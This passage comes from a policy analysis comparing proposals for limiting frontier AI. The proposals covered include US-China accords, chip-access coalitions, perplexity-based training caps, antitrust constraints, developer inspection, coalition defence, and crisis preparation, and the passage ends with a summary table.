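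Chinese contributors to the same Brookings collection broadly agree, with conditions. Qi Haotian wants cooperation to start with small, specific projects and not to hold back poorer countries' development. Zheng Lefeng doubts that an agreement between two countries is enough, because attackers will look for the least regulated system anywhere. Zheng would extend any bilateral understanding through the UN.

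The difficulty is deciding who counts as a third party. Anthropic attributed the 2025 spying campaign that used Claude to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. American officials would hesitate to tell Beijing how a company detects misuse if some offenders work for Beijing. Biological weapons are a better place to start than hacking, since neither government has much reason to protect someone trying to start an epidemic.

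Common rules on refusals would work for hosted models but not for open-weight ones, whose safeguards users can remove. China would also have to stop its developers from publishing the most dangerous models, which its draft export controls from October might let it do. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor, thinks Chan's measures make sense but doubts they will be enough while the major powers are using advanced technology against each other.

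### Access in exchange for compliance

A coalition could offer chips and hosted models to states that accept its safety rules and withhold them from states that refuse. The 2025 proposal to certify states and restrict trade with the rest is one version of this. The American grouping Pax Silica already includes many of the countries such a coalition would need, although its declaration covers supply chains, not safety. Chatham House reports that some scholars, including Anton Leicht, think an alliance built on such interests may eventually be stronger than one built on shared values.

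Offering access to chips would probably attract more members to an agreement than offering access to models. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a state that stayed outside could download a model nearly as good for free, but it would still need chips for its data centres.

The coalition enforces its rules mainly by threatening to cut off members' access, but that threat also gives members a reason to find other suppliers. Britons lost access to Fable overnight in June because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government that had nothing to do with Britain. A government that remembers this may want a guarantee of supply before it joins, but a firm guarantee would weaken the threat. One compromise would be to specify in advance which violations justify a cut-off and who decides.

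China would probably see the coalition as another attempt to contain it. American chip companies might welcome easier sales to members, but Nvidia has fought rules that close off large markets.

### Limits that companies set together

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that developers measure their models by perplexity and use it to set common safety standards. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage the model has not seen, testers record the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens:

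loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower scores.

Developers would promise not to go below a given perplexity until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone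 to check compliance or set a penalty.

One clear advantage over a compute threshold is that perplexity falls when a developer pretrains a model more efficiently, even if training compute does not rise. A researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, made this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers the measure an excellent research tool but warned that a limit based on it would have drawbacks that a complete system would need to offset. The measure excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well, so a cap would encourage them to rely on that stage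 more. Reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use a pause to find better training methods.

A limit on perplexity could miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

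Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a year under a cap would still yield about six months' worth of progress (range: four to nine). It could yield more, because developers would put more effort into whatever the cap did not cover. Halving the pace would still have a larger effect than anything governments have agreed to.

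Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 120 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. It would be harder to agree on a test text that no company had trained on, and to confirm that each company had tested its best model.

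The companies also have to decide how much of their lead to risk. Chinese developers could keep improving until they reached the same limit, so a pause longer than the capability lag could erase the American companies' whole lead. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which is why they want rules that bind everyone. A common limit would also benefit OpenAI commercially if it held back a rival about to overtake it.

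### What competition law would allow

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a lawsuit has already accused AI companies of doing so. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California. They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable.

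The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves on restraint, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A court may decide that public replies to an essay were not an agreement, but it would be much harder to argue that about a signed promise to stop at a given perplexity.

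Safety may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court would not accept that competition itself was unreasonable. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

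Most of the experts the Chamber consulted opposed an exemption for AI, partly because industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Many would welcome guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure the companies but not stop their customers from suing.

Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Agreeing on common tests or on how to report incidents would probably carry much less legal risk for companies than agreeing on a ceiling for development. The safest way for them to seek a ceiling is to ask Congress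 to impose it, but the proposal would then face the lobbying it was meant to avoid.

### Defence and domestic oversight

Koonin thinks governments should prepare for capable AI instead of trying to prevent it. He would strengthen critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, develop ways to detect and counter hostile systems, and protect model weights from theft. He compares this to civil defence. This approach requires no agreement with China, and it works against downloaded models as well as hosted ones.

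Defence is a better substitute for limits in cybersecurity than in biology, because companies can fix software much faster than they can develop and distribute a vaccine.

Koonin also wants American developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to them. Officials would stay in contact with each developer, as bank examiners do with banks, and could demand changes before a problem became a crisis. He considers the comparison imperfect because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its models' weights. This underestimates the government's leverage, because a frontier developer needs American chips, data centres and customers that it could not easily replace.

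His recommendation that the United States keep its lead is harder to reconcile with the narrow agreements he supports. He argues that the leading developers should answer to democratic institutions, but Chinese supporters of limits have found that American talk of dominance weakens their position at home. He also recommends public funding for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which could eventually make agreements easier to check.

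Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, propose with several colleagues a partnership between allied governments and companies. As Koonin summarises it, the partnership would be "on a historic scale", and its members would jointly assess threats from AI and develop countermeasures. Zelikow's group considers past arms control a poor template for AI.

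Such an enterprise would have to study dangerous capabilities, and perhaps build them, to learn what an attacker could do. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish this work from preparation for an attack, and China might respond with a similar programme. The coalition could publish many of its repairs and share some with rivals, but doing so would reveal which flaws its members had found. Defence contractors and AI companies would have good reason to support the spending, so this proposal should do better in Washington than most.

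### Schneier's case that collective action is out of reach

After the order against Fable, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that restricting any one model would achieve little. His essay on Schneier on Security, *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, attributes much of the danger to the ordinary software around a model, called the harness or scaffolding. A company in Prague used a smaller, cheaper model with a better harness to reproduce the few Anthropic hacking results that outsiders could verify. Writing a harness doesn't require a large data centre, so neither a compute band nor a perplexity cap would cover it.

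Schneier expects open models to be less than a year behind the frontier, so a ban would bring only a short delay. He thinks the delay would be useful if the world used it to decide what to do, but he sees no institution that could organise this and no willingness in Washington to regulate the companies. He recommends a public option consisting of publicly funded open-source models, with harnesses that balance usefulness against safety.

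He is right that no world government exists to regulate AI companies, but a limit on frontier models would at first need only two governments and a few companies. His public option would help people who want a trustworthy system, and researchers could examine it. But it would not stop an attacker from choosing a different model, and if the public models were very capable, attackers could use those too.

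### What governments could prepare before a crisis

Chatham House suspects that lasting international rules may come only after a crisis, and it thinks no existing international body looks ready to manage one. OpenAI has called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, but nobody has created it.

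Waiting for a crisis to prompt limits is risky, because the crisis would have to be bad enough to change minds in both Washington and Beijing, yet limited enough for both countries to recover. It might also lead each government to blame the other. If the model responsible had open weights, any new limit would come too late to restrict that model.

The Fable order shows how a government may act when it is unprepared. Officials acted within about a day of Amazon's warning, before there was an agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was.

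The two governments could do much of the preparation without giving up a capability. They could agree now on what counts as a critical incident and adopt the 72-hour reporting period. The GCSP notes that aviation and nuclear power adopted similar practices without waiting for treaties. Officials could use the hotline regularly, as Chan suggests, so that they know each other before an emergency. Scientists from both countries could agree on tests of whether AI models help with biological weapons, and on what evidence would show who was behind an attack. Chatham House warns that governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, and they would find it even harder to agree on a trusted source of evidence during an attack.

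### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Would rivals accept it? | Can anyone check it? | Would it survive domestic lobbying? | Does it reach models released abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China accord with a compute band | Possibly, since it leaves state programmes alone | Large training runs, yes; test results, only with access | Probably, if testing is quick | Chinese models, if Beijing enforces it |
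| Bans on particular uses | Most likely for biological weapons | Partly, through DNA orders; otherwise hardly | Mostly, though arms makers may object | No, but screening can stop some misuse |
| Cooperation against terrorists and criminals | Yes for biology, doubtful for hacking | Partly, but cheating gains little | Probably | Chinese models, if the rules cover publication |
| Access in exchange for compliance | Some smaller states; probably not China | Chips more easily than models | Uncertain, because chip sellers want large markets | Only models from member states |
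| Company limits based on perplexity | American developers perhaps, if rivals join | Only with access to the pretrained models | Companies support it, but antitrust law is an obstacle | No |
| Confidential inspection of developers | No consent needed | Yes, with legal powers and enough staff | Uncertain | No |
| Coalition defence | No consent needed, but China may respond in kind | Hard for rivals to distinguish from attack | Yes, since contractors would profit | Yes, by reducing the harm they do |
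| Public AI option | No consent needed | Yes, because the models are open | Closed developers may resist | No |
| Rules prepared for a crisis | More likely after a disaster than before | Depends on methods developed beforehand | More easily while the public is alarmed | Only models not yet published |

Any limit on Chinese open-weight models depends on Beijing's consent, and the measures that don't need it leave Chinese developers free to publish. Defence is the main approach in the table that still helps after a model is published. It also increases the value of the short delays that limits can create.
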